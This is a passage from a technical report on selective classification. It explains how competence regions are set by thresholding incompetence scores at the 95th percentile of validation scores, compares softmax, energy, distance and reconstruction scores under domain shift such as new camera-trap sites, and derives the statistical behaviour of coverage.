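# Competence regions set at the 95th percentile of validation scores: coverage, accuracy and rejection in selective classification

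## What a competence region is

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input resembles nothing in its training data. A selective classifier, or classifier with a reject option, can decline to answer. One way to make an ordinary classifier selective, without changing the classifier itself, is to give each input a score that is higher where the classifier is likely to be less reliable. The operator then picks a cut-off. The competence region is the set of inputs that score at or below the cut-off. The system accepts the classifier's answers for these inputs and rejects all others. A simple choice of cut-off is the 95th percentile of scores on held-out data from the same source as the training data, which puts 95% of the held-out data inside the region.

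Wildlife monitoring shows why a competence region is useful. Biologists photograph animals with camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion, and experts then sort the photos by hand, which limits how much data a study can handle. An automatic classifier would help, but labels usually come from a few pilot sites, while the cameras are spread across many. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much the error rate rises at new sites. Their data covered 20 camera sites in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 animal classes. They trained a network on photos from ten of the sites, then tested it on photos taken at those ten sites on other days and at nine sites not used in training. With empty frames excluded, the error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both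 groups, so the main change was the scene around the animals. Cropping each photo to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high.

*Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (2022) reviews earlier work and reports accuracies from 59% to 82% at camera sites absent from training. Accuracy can fall further in a new region, and *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that it sometimes collapses because the backgrounds differ and some species were not in the training data. Researchers are still working on transfer between regions, and the evaluation in *WildIng* (2026) uses photos from African savanna and from the deserts and woodlands of the southwestern United States.

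For 1,000 new photos, a classifier with a 41% error rate would give a biologist about 590 correct labels and 410 wrong ones, mixed together. Checking every photo by hand would defeat the purpose of the classifier. A selective classifier keeps the labels most likely to be right and sends the remaining photos to the biologist.

### Score, threshold and region

Write f for the classifier, x for an input and s(x) for the incompetence score, a single number that depends on both the input and the classifier. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, give a simple example: the distance from a new image to the nearest training image, measured in the network's feature space (the list of numbers that the network computes from an image just before it picks a class). The greater the distance, the less familiar the image. Given a threshold α, the competence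 region is the set

X(α) = {x : s(x) ≤ α},

and the rejected set is everything with s(x) > α. An input that lands exactly on the threshold counts as accepted. Raising α can only add inputs, so the region for a low threshold always lies inside the region for a higher one. The region belongs to one classifier and one score, and retraining the network changes it. No label appears in the definition, so a program can tell whether a photo lies inside the region without knowing what animal is in it.

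Much of the literature uses confidence scores instead of incompetence scores. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a confidence score κ(x), which is higher when the classifier is more likely to be right, and accepts an input when κ(x) ≥ θ. Setting s(x) = −κ(x) and α = −θ, and accepting when s(x) ≤ α, gives the same decisions. The rest of this report uses incompetence scores, so a higher score means the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

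Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs on a set of inputs:

- Coverage is the number of accepted inputs divided by the number of all inputs.
- Selective accuracy is the number of accepted inputs that the classifier labels correctly, divided by the number of accepted inputs. Selective risk is the error rate on the same accepted inputs, or one minus the selective accuracy.

Suppose 200 photos arrive from a new site, 120 of them score at or below α, and the classifier is right on 102 of those 120. Coverage is 60%, selective accuracy is 85% and selective risk is 15%. If the classifier would have been right on 16 of the 80 rejected photos, its accuracy over all 200 is 118 out of 200, or 59%. Selective accuracy and selective risk exclude the 80 rejected photos, which someone else now has to handle.

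Coverage and selective accuracy can each be maximized at the expense of the other. Accepting every input gives full coverage and the classifier's ordinary accuracy. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input. Selective accuracy therefore gives very little information without coverage. The usual way to show both is a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

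### Data from the same source and from a new one

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. For the camera traps, photos from the ten training sites are ID and photos from the other sites are OOD. The boundary is imprecise, because the same camera is a slightly different source six months later, when the vegetation and the animals present have changed. Splitting the photos from the training sites at a single date had introduced these seasonal changes, so Beery and colleagues separated training from test photos by odd and even days instead.

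Müller and colleagues use four separate datasets. They fit the classifier, and any score that needs fitting, on the ID training set. They use the ID validation set, which the classifier does not train on, to choose training settings and to compute the percentile of the scores. They measure the classifier's accuracy on ID data with the ID test set, which does not influence the training settings or the percentile. The OOD test set comes from a source that is not represented in the other three.

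That last set is included because Müller and colleagues study domain generalization, which means training on several sources, or domains, to predict well on an unseen one. They leave out each domain in turn. With four camera sites, they train on three and test on the fourth. In another collection, they train on photographs, paintings and sketches and test on cartoons of the same kinds of things. The standard version of the problem assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not, so a coyote is still labeled a coyote against an unfamiliar hillside. Müller and colleagues call the setting a closed world when the new domain contains only known classes, and an open world when it also contains classes that were absent from training. In an open world, the classifier has no correct label to choose for some inputs, so rejecting them is the only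 good outcome.

Rejecting every OOD input is useless in domain generalization, because almost every input in the new domain is OOD. A perfect OOD detector at a new camera site would reject every photo, so coverage would be zero and the biologist would be back to sorting by hand. It would also reject many photos that the classifier can label, since the network of Beery and colleagues labelled about 59% of the photos from new sites correctly. The decision to reject a photo should therefore depend on whether the classifier can label it, which cannot be determined just from knowing that the photo came from a different source.

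Müller and colleagues nevertheless take their scores from the OOD-detection literature. They assume that familiarity is equivalent to competence, so that a score built to flag unfamiliar inputs can also be used to flag likely errors. This assumption can fail in both directions. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two grounds for rejecting an input. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training examples. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer in that part of the input space, however familiar it is, for instance because two classes overlap there. A blurred night photo that could show a coyote or a bobcat is hard to classify even if it is familiar because the camera supplied thousands of training images. A sharp daylight photo of a coyote at a new site may be easy to classify despite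 being unfamiliar. Scores differ in how well they detect novelty and ambiguity, and changing the threshold cannot correct a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order.

### The reject option since 1957

The idea predates the neural networks it is now applied to. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents, where worn print and noisy electronics made some characters ambiguous. In the paper, a machine that recognises c characters has c + 1 possible decisions, one for each character and one to reject. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and derived the rule with the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered how to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate.

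It also mentions a cruder scheme, in which the machine computes one output per character and rejects the character whenever the second-highest output exceeds a preset fraction of the highest. In this report's terms, the ratio of the second-highest output to the highest is an incompetence score and the preset fraction is α. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) later derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection under the optimum rule.

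Chow's optimum rules need the probabilities behind the data, which a designer rarely has. For decades most later work, by El-Yaniv and Wiener's account, built reject mechanisms into particular learning methods on the principle "when in doubt, refuse to classify", without a general theory of how much accuracy a given loss of coverage could buy. Their 2010 paper set out to supply one. It treats a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where g(x) is the probability of accepting input x, and defines

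coverage = E[g(X)],  risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

Here E is an average over the distribution of inputs X and their true labels Y, and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A competence region is the special case in which g(x) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and the formulas then reduce to the two ratios given earlier. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a learner choosing among finitely many candidate rules, one of which is perfect, can guarantee zero errors and still accept nearly everything once it has enough examples. But for linear classifiers, which form an infinite family, they showed that under some distributions any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input.

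Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this framework to deep networks in 2017. They started with a trained network and looked only for a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted inputs below a user-chosen target. They preferred a target to Chow's weights because the weights are often hard to specify, such as the weight to give an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Their guarantee, like the earlier theory, assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled data used to set the threshold.

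Müller and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2023. Without data from the new domain, they could not measure the classifier's competence there or compute the best threshold in Chow's sense. They therefore set the threshold from ID data alone, at the 95th percentile of the validation scores, and called the set of accepted inputs the competence region. Like Chow's second goal, this rule fixes a rejection rate in advance, here 5%. But it uses a proxy score instead of known probabilities, and the rejection rate holds only for data like the validation set. Müller and colleagues describe this choice as favouring coverage over accuracy, because it rejects so little of the ID data.

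### What the 95% counts

The threshold α95 is the score that 95% of the validation inputs do not exceed. With 1,000 validation photos, it is about the 950th score in ascending order. The 95% is the share of validation inputs accepted, not the accuracy or the probability that an accepted answer is right.

The threshold is set without using the labels of the validation photos. If the labels were swapped so that every coyote became a bobcat, the same classifier would have the same scores and the same α95, although its measured accuracy would be very different.

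A classifier with the 19.06% error rate that Beery and colleagues found for camera-trap photos at familiar sites would label about 809 of 1,000 validation photos correctly and 191 incorrectly. A threshold at the 95th percentile rejects 50 of these photos. Accuracy on the 950 accepted photos is 85% in the best case, where all 50 rejected labels are wrong, and 80% in the worst case, where all 50 are right. No score can therefore bring this classifier to 95% accuracy by rejecting 5% of the photos. For the cropped photos, with their 8.14% error rate, the same calculation gives a range from 91% to 97%, which includes 95%.

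The classifier may be far more reliable on a photo with a very low score than on one just under the threshold, though both are inside the region, so the 95% figure does not describe any single photo. At a new site, the share of photos accepted is no longer 95% either. In camera-trap tests by Müller and colleagues, the median coverage was 37% with one score and 85% with another.

"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate labels, such as "coyote or bobcat", instead of a single label. There it means how often the set contains the true label. A conformal method with 95% coverage is meant to include the true label 95% of the time on data like those used to calibrate it, though it may do so by returning long lists. A selective classifier with 95% coverage answers 95% of the time, and most of its answers could be wrong. *Selective prediction-set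 models with coverage rate guarantees* deals with medical models that do both, leaving difficult cases to a clinician and returning a set of candidate answers for the others. The "coverage rate" in its title refers to the sets. For competence regions, coverage always means the share of inputs accepted.

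## How scores rank inputs

For each image, a trained network computes the feature vector h(x) described above. Its last layer turns this vector into one number per class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the highest logit. Of the nine scores Müller and colleagues tested, four use the logits, four use the features, and one, ViM, uses both. None of them requires retraining the network.

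### Scores from the logits

Write z_1, …, z_C for the logits of the C classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people often read as class probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)].

The three simplest scores are:

- Maximum softmax: s(x) = −max p_j
- Maximum logit: s(x) = −max z_j
- Energy: s(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)]

The minus signs turn these confidence scores into incompetence scores.

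The maximum softmax score is high when the leading class is barely ahead of the others. It depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit would leave it unchanged. The maximum logit score and the energy score would both fall by 5, because they depend on the overall level of the logits. They are high when no class has a large logit. The energy score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit score, because the largest logit dominates the sum inside it, and the two never differ by more than log C. The fourth logit score, Energy-ReAct, is the energy after capping unusually large feature values.

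Suppose a camera-trap network knows three classes, coyote, bobcat and rabbit, and produces these (invented) logits for three photos:

| Photo | Logits (coyote, bobcat, rabbit) | Maximum softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote in clear daylight | 8, 1, 0 | −0.999 | −8.00 |
| Blurred coyote or bobcat at night | 6, 5.8, 0 | −0.549 | −6.60 |
| Porcupine, a species absent from training | 3, 0, −1 | −0.936 | −3.07 |

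For the night photo, the exponentials of the logits are about 403, 330 and 1, and their sum is about 735. The largest softmax value is 403/735, or 0.549, and the energy score is −log 735, or −6.60. For the porcupine, the exponentials are about 20.1, 1 and 0.4. Their sum is only 21.5, but the coyote class accounts for 94% of it.

The two scores rank the last two photos in opposite orders. If α95 were −0.60 for maximum softmax and −4.00 for energy, the softmax score would reject the night photo and accept the porcupine as a coyote, and the energy score would do the reverse.

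### Scores from the features

Deep-KNN measures how far an input lies from the training data. Its score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th nearest training feature:

s(x) = ‖h(x) − h_(k)‖.

With k = 1, this is the nearest-neighbor distance from the earlier example. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, found that a nearest-neighbor score was very sensitive to k, the task and the classifier, and chose k = 2 because it worked best in their tests.

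The Mahalanobis score replaces individual training images with a summary of each class. Let μ_j be the average training feature of class j, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features spread around their class averages in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for that spread:

s(x) = min over j of (h(x) − μ_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_j).

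If the training features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a step of 5 from the average adds 25 to the score in the first direction and 0.25 in the second.

A Gaussian mixture model describes the training features as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, and the score is high where the resulting density is low:

s(x) = −log[w_1 N(h(x); μ_1, Σ_1) + … + w_M N(h(x); μ_M, Σ_M)].

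Here N is the density of a cluster with a given center and spread, and the weights w add up to one. The clusters don't have to match the classes, so day and night photos of coyotes could form separate clusters.

PCA reconstruction error starts from the observation that training features usually vary mostly in a limited number of directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions, which form the columns of a matrix P. Projecting a feature vector onto them and back gives an approximation, and the score is the size of what is lost:

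ĥ = μ + PPᵀ(h(x) − μ),  s(x) = ‖h(x) − ĥ‖,

where μ is the average of all training features. The score is high when the image has feature components that are rare in the training data. But an input can be very far from every training image and still have a score of zero, provided that it lies along the retained directions.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, treats this lost part as evidence for an extra class, "none of the above". The extra class has the logit z_0 = b‖h(x) − ĥ‖, where the constant b puts it on a similar scale to the ordinary logits. The score is the softmax value of the extra class:

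s(x) = exp(z_0) / [exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)].

ViM ranks inputs in the same order as the sum of z_0 and the energy score. It is therefore high when the reconstruction error is large, all the ordinary logits are low, or both.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The night photo is ambiguous between known classes, and the porcupine is unlike the training data. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the ideal rules for rejecting these two kinds of input. For errors among known classes, the ideal rule is Chow's, which rejects x when the probability of its most likely class, max P(j | x), falls below a fixed level, however common x is. For inputs from outside the known classes, the ideal rule rejects x when the ratio p(x | in) / p(x | out) is too low. This ratio compares how common inputs like x are in the familiar source and in the unfamiliar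 one, regardless of class.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bell curves on a line. Suppose each photo has a single numerical feature x, centered at −2 for coyotes and +2 for bobcats, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and that the two animals are equally common. The probability that a photo with feature x shows a bobcat is then 1/(1 + exp(−4x)).

At x = 0 the probability is 50%, so a classifier can only guess, and the maximum softmax score is at its highest. At x = 10 the formula gives a probability of almost exactly 1, although the point is eight standard deviations from the nearest class and almost no training photos lie there. A softmax score that followed this formula perfectly would be at its lowest for such inputs. The distance to the nearest class center, which is 8 here, would flag them.

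Distance scores fail on different inputs. Both x = 0 and x = 4 are 2 away from the nearest center, so no threshold on this distance can reject one and accept the other. Yet the classifier does no better than chance at x = 0, while at x = 4 the probability that the animal is a coyote is about one in nine million. A nearest-neighbor distance can do even worse, because a large training set contains many photos near x = 0, so the score there would be low.

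Finding unfamiliar inputs overlaps in part with finding errors, because some unfamiliar inputs fall between the known classes, where the softmax values are also low. Zhu and colleagues say this is why maximum softmax is a reasonable baseline for both tasks.

### Why only the order of the scores matters

The competence region depends only on the order of the scores. Applying any strictly increasing function φ to every score s(x) keeps the validation inputs in the same order, so the same input is at the 95th percentile and the new threshold is φ(α95). Because φ is strictly increasing, φ(s(x)) ≤ φ(α95) holds exactly when s(x) ≤ α95, so the region contains the same inputs as before, including inputs from new sources. For example, the scores −max p_j, 1 − max p_j and −log(max p_j) give the same region with different thresholds.

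A function applied to the scores has to be strictly increasing to guarantee the same competence region, because ties can change the region. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each score with one of a few values. If 12% of the validation inputs share the highest value, that value is the 95th percentile, and the rule accepts every validation input instead of 95% of them.

Ties among low scores are harmless at a 95th-percentile threshold. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that computers often round the largest softmax values to exactly 1. They measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher incompetence score than a randomly chosen right one. For a vision transformer, a type of image network, on the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10, standard 32-bit arithmetic caused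 rounding errors at a rate of 82% and lowered AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. But the tied inputs have the lowest incompetence scores, well inside the competence region, so the rounding would barely change which inputs the threshold accepts, despite the large drop in AUROC.

Calibration is a common reason to rescale scores. It adjusts a classifier's confidences to match its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the inputs with a confidence of 0.8. The most widely used method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax. With two classes, this never changes the order of the maximum softmax scores, because the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more classes it can. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give this example:

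| Input | Logits | Largest softmax value at T = 1 | Largest softmax value at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Input A's highest logit is clearly above two equal rivals, while input B's is almost tied with one rival and far above the other. At a low temperature the closest rival matters most, so B looks less reliable. At a higher temperature the more distant rivals count for more, and A looks less reliable. Liang and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the ranking of inputs depends only on the gap between the two highest logits. They proposed using this gap, the logit margin, as a confidence score because multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks inputs.

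Researchers disagree about how often such swaps happen. Liang and colleagues call the sensitivity of softmax scores to the scale of the logits "disturbing", because someone could rescale the logits to make a score look better or worse without changing a single prediction. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps affect very few inputs, since two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak on its own, because two inputs that change places at T = 2 are still in the new order at T = 3. Their conclusion has better support from Zhu and colleagues, who tested temperature scaling on three networks and two image collections. With T fitted on validation data, AUROC fell by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points in all six cases. Even with T fitted on the test data, it rose by less than 0.3 points.

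Rabanser and Papernot compared temperature scaling with two methods that can reorder inputs more freely. Self-adaptive training revises the labels of uncertain examples while the network learns. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of five networks that start from different random values. The main test used three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and averaged the results over five runs. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the distance from the best possible ranking largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training slightly improved both calibration and ranking, and the ensembles improved ranking the most. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photos. It also held for a language model answering multiple-choice questions, where they tested only temperature scaling and an ensemble.

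Both of the better methods change the classifier as well as the score, so they can't be applied to an existing network by replacing its score alone. Another experiment suggests that a single network's features contain information that its softmax score does not use. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small additional network to predict errors from the features. On CIFAR-100 and the car photos, its predictions were substantially better than the ordinary network's confidence, with or without temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 there was little room for improvement.

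Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by softening the training labels. For one network on CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 90.1% to 81.4%, while accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. They found that it reduced the network's confidence in correct answers, which made them harder to separate from wrong ones.

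### Which scores find errors

Most benchmarks summarize a score with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. A competence region uses one point on this curve, so AURC is only a rough guide to how a score performs at α95.

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. They used six image collections, including camera-trap photos and tissue slides from different hospitals, with both convolutional networks (an older type of image network) and vision transformers. The test data included images like the training data, corrupted images, new variants of known classes, and new classes. A version of maximum softmax was best or close to best in every test except those with new classes. For the transformer on camera-trap photos from new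 locations, AURC was 7.1% with maximum softmax, 8.8% with maximum logit and 17.0% with the Mahalanobis score.

Results were mixed for inputs from new classes. When a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 also received images from TinyImageNet, which has different classes, the Mahalanobis score did better than maximum softmax, with an AURC of 18.5% against 20.8%. But when the new classes were animal species held out of the camera-trap data, maximum softmax was clearly better, at 26.7% against 36.0%.

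Liang and colleagues kept each classifier fixed and changed only the score. The table shows some of their AURC results. The first three columns are for a transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The last column is for a camera-trap classifier tested on about 8,000 photos from familiar sites and 43,000 from new ones.

| Score | ImageNet only | ImageNet plus corrupted images | ImageNet plus unknown classes | Camera traps, familiar and new sites |
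|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.4% | 4.8% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Maximum softmax | 3.4% | 5.9% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Maximum logit | 4.6% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| Energy | 6.9% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 34.4% |
| Deep-KNN | 4.6% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| ViM | 8.3% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |

Deep-KNN was best when the data included unknown classes, and the logit margin was best in the other three columns, though it barely beat maximum softmax on the camera-trap photos. Energy did very badly on those photos. Even at coverages up to 10%, where only the photos with the lowest energy scores remain, its selective risk averaged 36%, compared with 1.4% for maximum softmax. The two scores were much closer on a sentiment task with Amazon reviews from familiar and new users, where energy had an AURC of 14.4% and maximum softmax 14.0%.

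Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness on familiar data, where energy and maximum logit had a higher AURC than maximum softmax for all three of their networks on both CIFAR datasets. They attribute this to the purpose of the scores, since energy approximates the ideal rule for finding unfamiliar inputs, which is the wrong rule for finding ambiguous ones.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) asked whether the best score depends on the network and the degree of shift. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, with four training collections and five runs per configuration. They sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in the feature space of a separate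 model. They then used statistical tests to find groups of scores that were indistinguishable from the best.

For errors on familiar data, scores based on softmax probabilities did best on both kinds of network. For OOD images, the results differed:

| Degree of shift | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and maximum logit | No consistent winner; PCA reconstruction error, ViM and maximum logit among the best |
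| Middle | Energy, and scores that compare features with class averages or decision boundaries | Mainly a nonlinear version of PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | Scores based on class averages, decision boundaries or nearest neighbors | ViM and a related residual score among the best |

These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, since energy and ViM both did poorly in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as a failure. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD images only with ID images that the network had classified correctly, so scores weren't penalized for missing ordinary errors. Liang and colleagues included those errors, which a selective classifier also has to handle. The OOD images in the 2025 benchmark were also scenes, textures and house numbers, mostly things outside the training classes. The benchmark is therefore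 more informative about new classes, such as porcupines, than about known classes in new settings, such as coyotes in front of an unfamiliar hillside.

The two studies also define "near" differently. Jaeger and colleagues call a shift to new classes near when the new classes are similar kinds of objects, such as going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. On those shifts, the scores designed for OOD detection had already lost most of their advantage. The near group in the 2025 benchmark contains whichever of the scene, texture and digit collections were closest to the training images.

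Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the choice of score to the geometry of the features. In their convolutional networks, the training features of each class clustered tightly, and the class averages lined up with the weights of the last layer. Scores based on class averages work well in this case. The transformers showed this pattern much less, and reconstruction scores did better with them.

They then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from such measurements alone, without any OOD data. A predictor built on one convolutional architecture shortlisted about eight scores for networks of another. Compared with always using the strongest single score, using the best score on the shortlist cut the gap to the best of all 22 by 55% for near shifts and 80% for far ones. The method did not carry over to ImageNet models or fine-tuned transformers, where a random shortlist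 of the same size did about as well.

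## From validation scores to a threshold

The 95th-percentile rule turns validation scores into a cut-off by the same calculation, whichever score the operator uses.

### The procedure

1. Train the classifier and choose the score, then change neither. Anything the score has to learn, such as class averages, comes from the training set.
2. Compute the score of each of the n validation inputs.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest: s_(1) ≤ s_(2) ≤ … ≤ s_(n).
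4. Compute k = ⌈0.95(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and set α95 = s_(k).
5. Accept a new input x if s(x) ≤ α95, and reject it otherwise.

The procedure uses no labels. With 1,000 validation photos, 0.95 × 1,001 is 950.95, which rounds up to 951, so α95 is the 951st score. A plain percentile would be the 950th. The formula uses n + 1 to include the new photo. If that photo comes from the same source and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to land in any of 1,001 positions: below all the validation scores, between two neighboring scores, or above them all. The rule accepts the photo in 951 of these positions, so the probability of acceptance is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. With the 950th score, it would be just under 95%.

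This version of the rule comes from conformal prediction, which returns sets of candidate labels. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the standard guarantee that a new score falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 0.95 and less than 0.95 + 1/(n + 1). Conformal scores depend on the true labels, so the validation inputs must have labels. Incompetence scores don't depend on them, but the guarantee still holds because its proof uses only the order of the scores. For incompetence scores, the guarantee is about the share of inputs accepted.

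The rule needs at least 19 validation inputs. With 18, k is 19, but there is no 19th score. The usual convention is then to set the threshold to infinity and accept every input. With 19, α95 is the highest validation score, so a single unusual photo determines the threshold.

Ties can raise coverage above 95%, because the rule accepts every input that shares the threshold value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that coverage with ties is at least as high, in the statistical sense, as coverage without them. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, notes that an extra random number for each input can always break ties. This restores the exact guarantee, but the system may then accept one of two identical photos and reject the other.

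### How far coverage strays from 95%

The 95% guarantee is an average over all the validation sets the operator might have drawn. In practice the operator has one validation set and one threshold, and the share of familiar inputs below that threshold may be somewhat higher or lower than 95%.

The size of the error follows from a short argument, given for example in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026). Let F(s) be the share of all inputs from the source that score s or less. The realized coverage is then F(α95). If there are no ties, the values F(s_1), …, F(s_n) are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the score. F also keeps the scores in order, so F(α95) is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. Such a number follows a Beta distribution:

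realized coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

with mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)].

The distribution depends only on n and k. A good score and a useless one have the same coverage on familiar data. For the 95th percentile, the formula gives:

| Validation inputs (n) | k | Standard deviation of coverage | Range of coverage for 95% of validation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 2.1 points | 90.1% to 98.4% |
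| 1,000 | 951 | 0.7 points | 93.6% to 96.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,501 | 0.2 points | 94.6% to 95.4% |

The result is older than conformal prediction. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces it to Wilks's work on tolerance regions, which are ranges meant to contain a given share of a population.

Marques proves this result under a weaker assumption, that the validation and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The proof takes the new inputs one at a time. With n = 100, the first has a 96/101 (95.0%) chance of being accepted. The second has a 97/102 (95.1%) chance if the first was accepted and a 96/102 (94.1%) chance if it was rejected. The decisions are linked because they share a threshold, and each rejection is slight evidence that this threshold is low.

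In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on real images. They divided about 530,000 photos of house-number digits into 53 validation sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a threshold meant to reject 10% of familiar images, then measured the share of the remaining photos (more than 520,000) that it rejected. The 53 results closely matched the predicted Beta distribution.

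Marques also calculated how many validation inputs an operator needs for a 95% chance that coverage is within a given distance of 95%. The smallest sufficient number is 1,806 for one percentage point, 7,278 for half a point and 29 for five points. The last figure is misleading, because a slightly larger set can fall short. With 29 inputs, α95 is the highest score and coverage averages 96.7%. With 39, α95 is the second-highest score, coverage averages 95%, and the chance of being within five points drops to 91%.

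The share of a small batch that is accepted depends more on which inputs happen to be in the batch than on error in the threshold. For a batch of 200 familiar photos, the accepted share has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points when the threshold is set from 1,000 validation photos, and 1.6 when it is set from 10,000. Seeing 93% acceptance in such a batch is therefore no reason to suspect the threshold.

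All these figures hold only if each validation input adds new information. Camera traps often take several frames in a row, so 1,000 photos may be 100 bursts of nearly identical frames, which determine the threshold about as precisely as 100 separate photos would. Ramos and colleagues show more generally that dependence among the validation scores changes the distribution of coverage. The figures also don't apply when new inputs come from a different source, such as a new camera site.

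### Why training scores give the wrong threshold

Holding data back for the threshold is worthwhile even though the training set is much larger, because a network fits its training inputs more closely than new ones. Its incompetence scores on training inputs are therefore too low, and a threshold based on them rejects too many new inputs.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by setting maximum-softmax thresholds on the training images and checking coverage on the test images. A threshold meant to accept 75% of images accepted 64.16%, and one meant to accept 95% accepted 82.30%, rejecting more than three times as many as intended. Over six targets from 70% to 95%, coverage missed the target by an average of 12 percentage points.

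If α95 were computed from the training images, a score based on the distance to the nearest training image would fail. Each training image is its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero, so α95 would be zero and the rule would reject every new image whose features don't exactly match those of a training image.

SelectiveNet is itself a network that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time, with a penalty during training if it accepts too few inputs. Its coverage was closer to the targets but still wrong, at 80.17% for a target of 75% and 90.99% for a target of 95%. For both kinds of network, Geifman and El-Yaniv's remedy is to take the percentile from a separate, unlabeled validation set. They add a bound on the remaining error. With probability 1 − δ, coverage is within

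ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

of the target. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 4.3 points. The Beta distribution gives a much tighter range of about 1.4 points either way, partly because the bound has to hold for every target, including 50%, where coverage varies most.

A milder form of the problem can arise with a proper validation set. Müller and colleagues use theirs both to choose training settings and to compute α95. The chosen settings may suit the validation inputs slightly better than new inputs, so coverage may fall slightly below 95% even on familiar data. A third held-out set, used only for the threshold, avoids this.

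### The threshold as a hypothesis test

The 95th-percentile rule is also a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the same source as the validation data, and the test rejects this hypothesis when the input's score is above α95. A false alarm occurs when the test rejects an input from that source, which happens for 5% of such inputs. A miss occurs when the test accepts an input from another source.

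Novello and colleagues describe the test in terms of p-values. The p-value of an input is the probability that a familiar input would score at least as high. Its estimate from the validation set is

p(x) = (1 + number of validation scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1),

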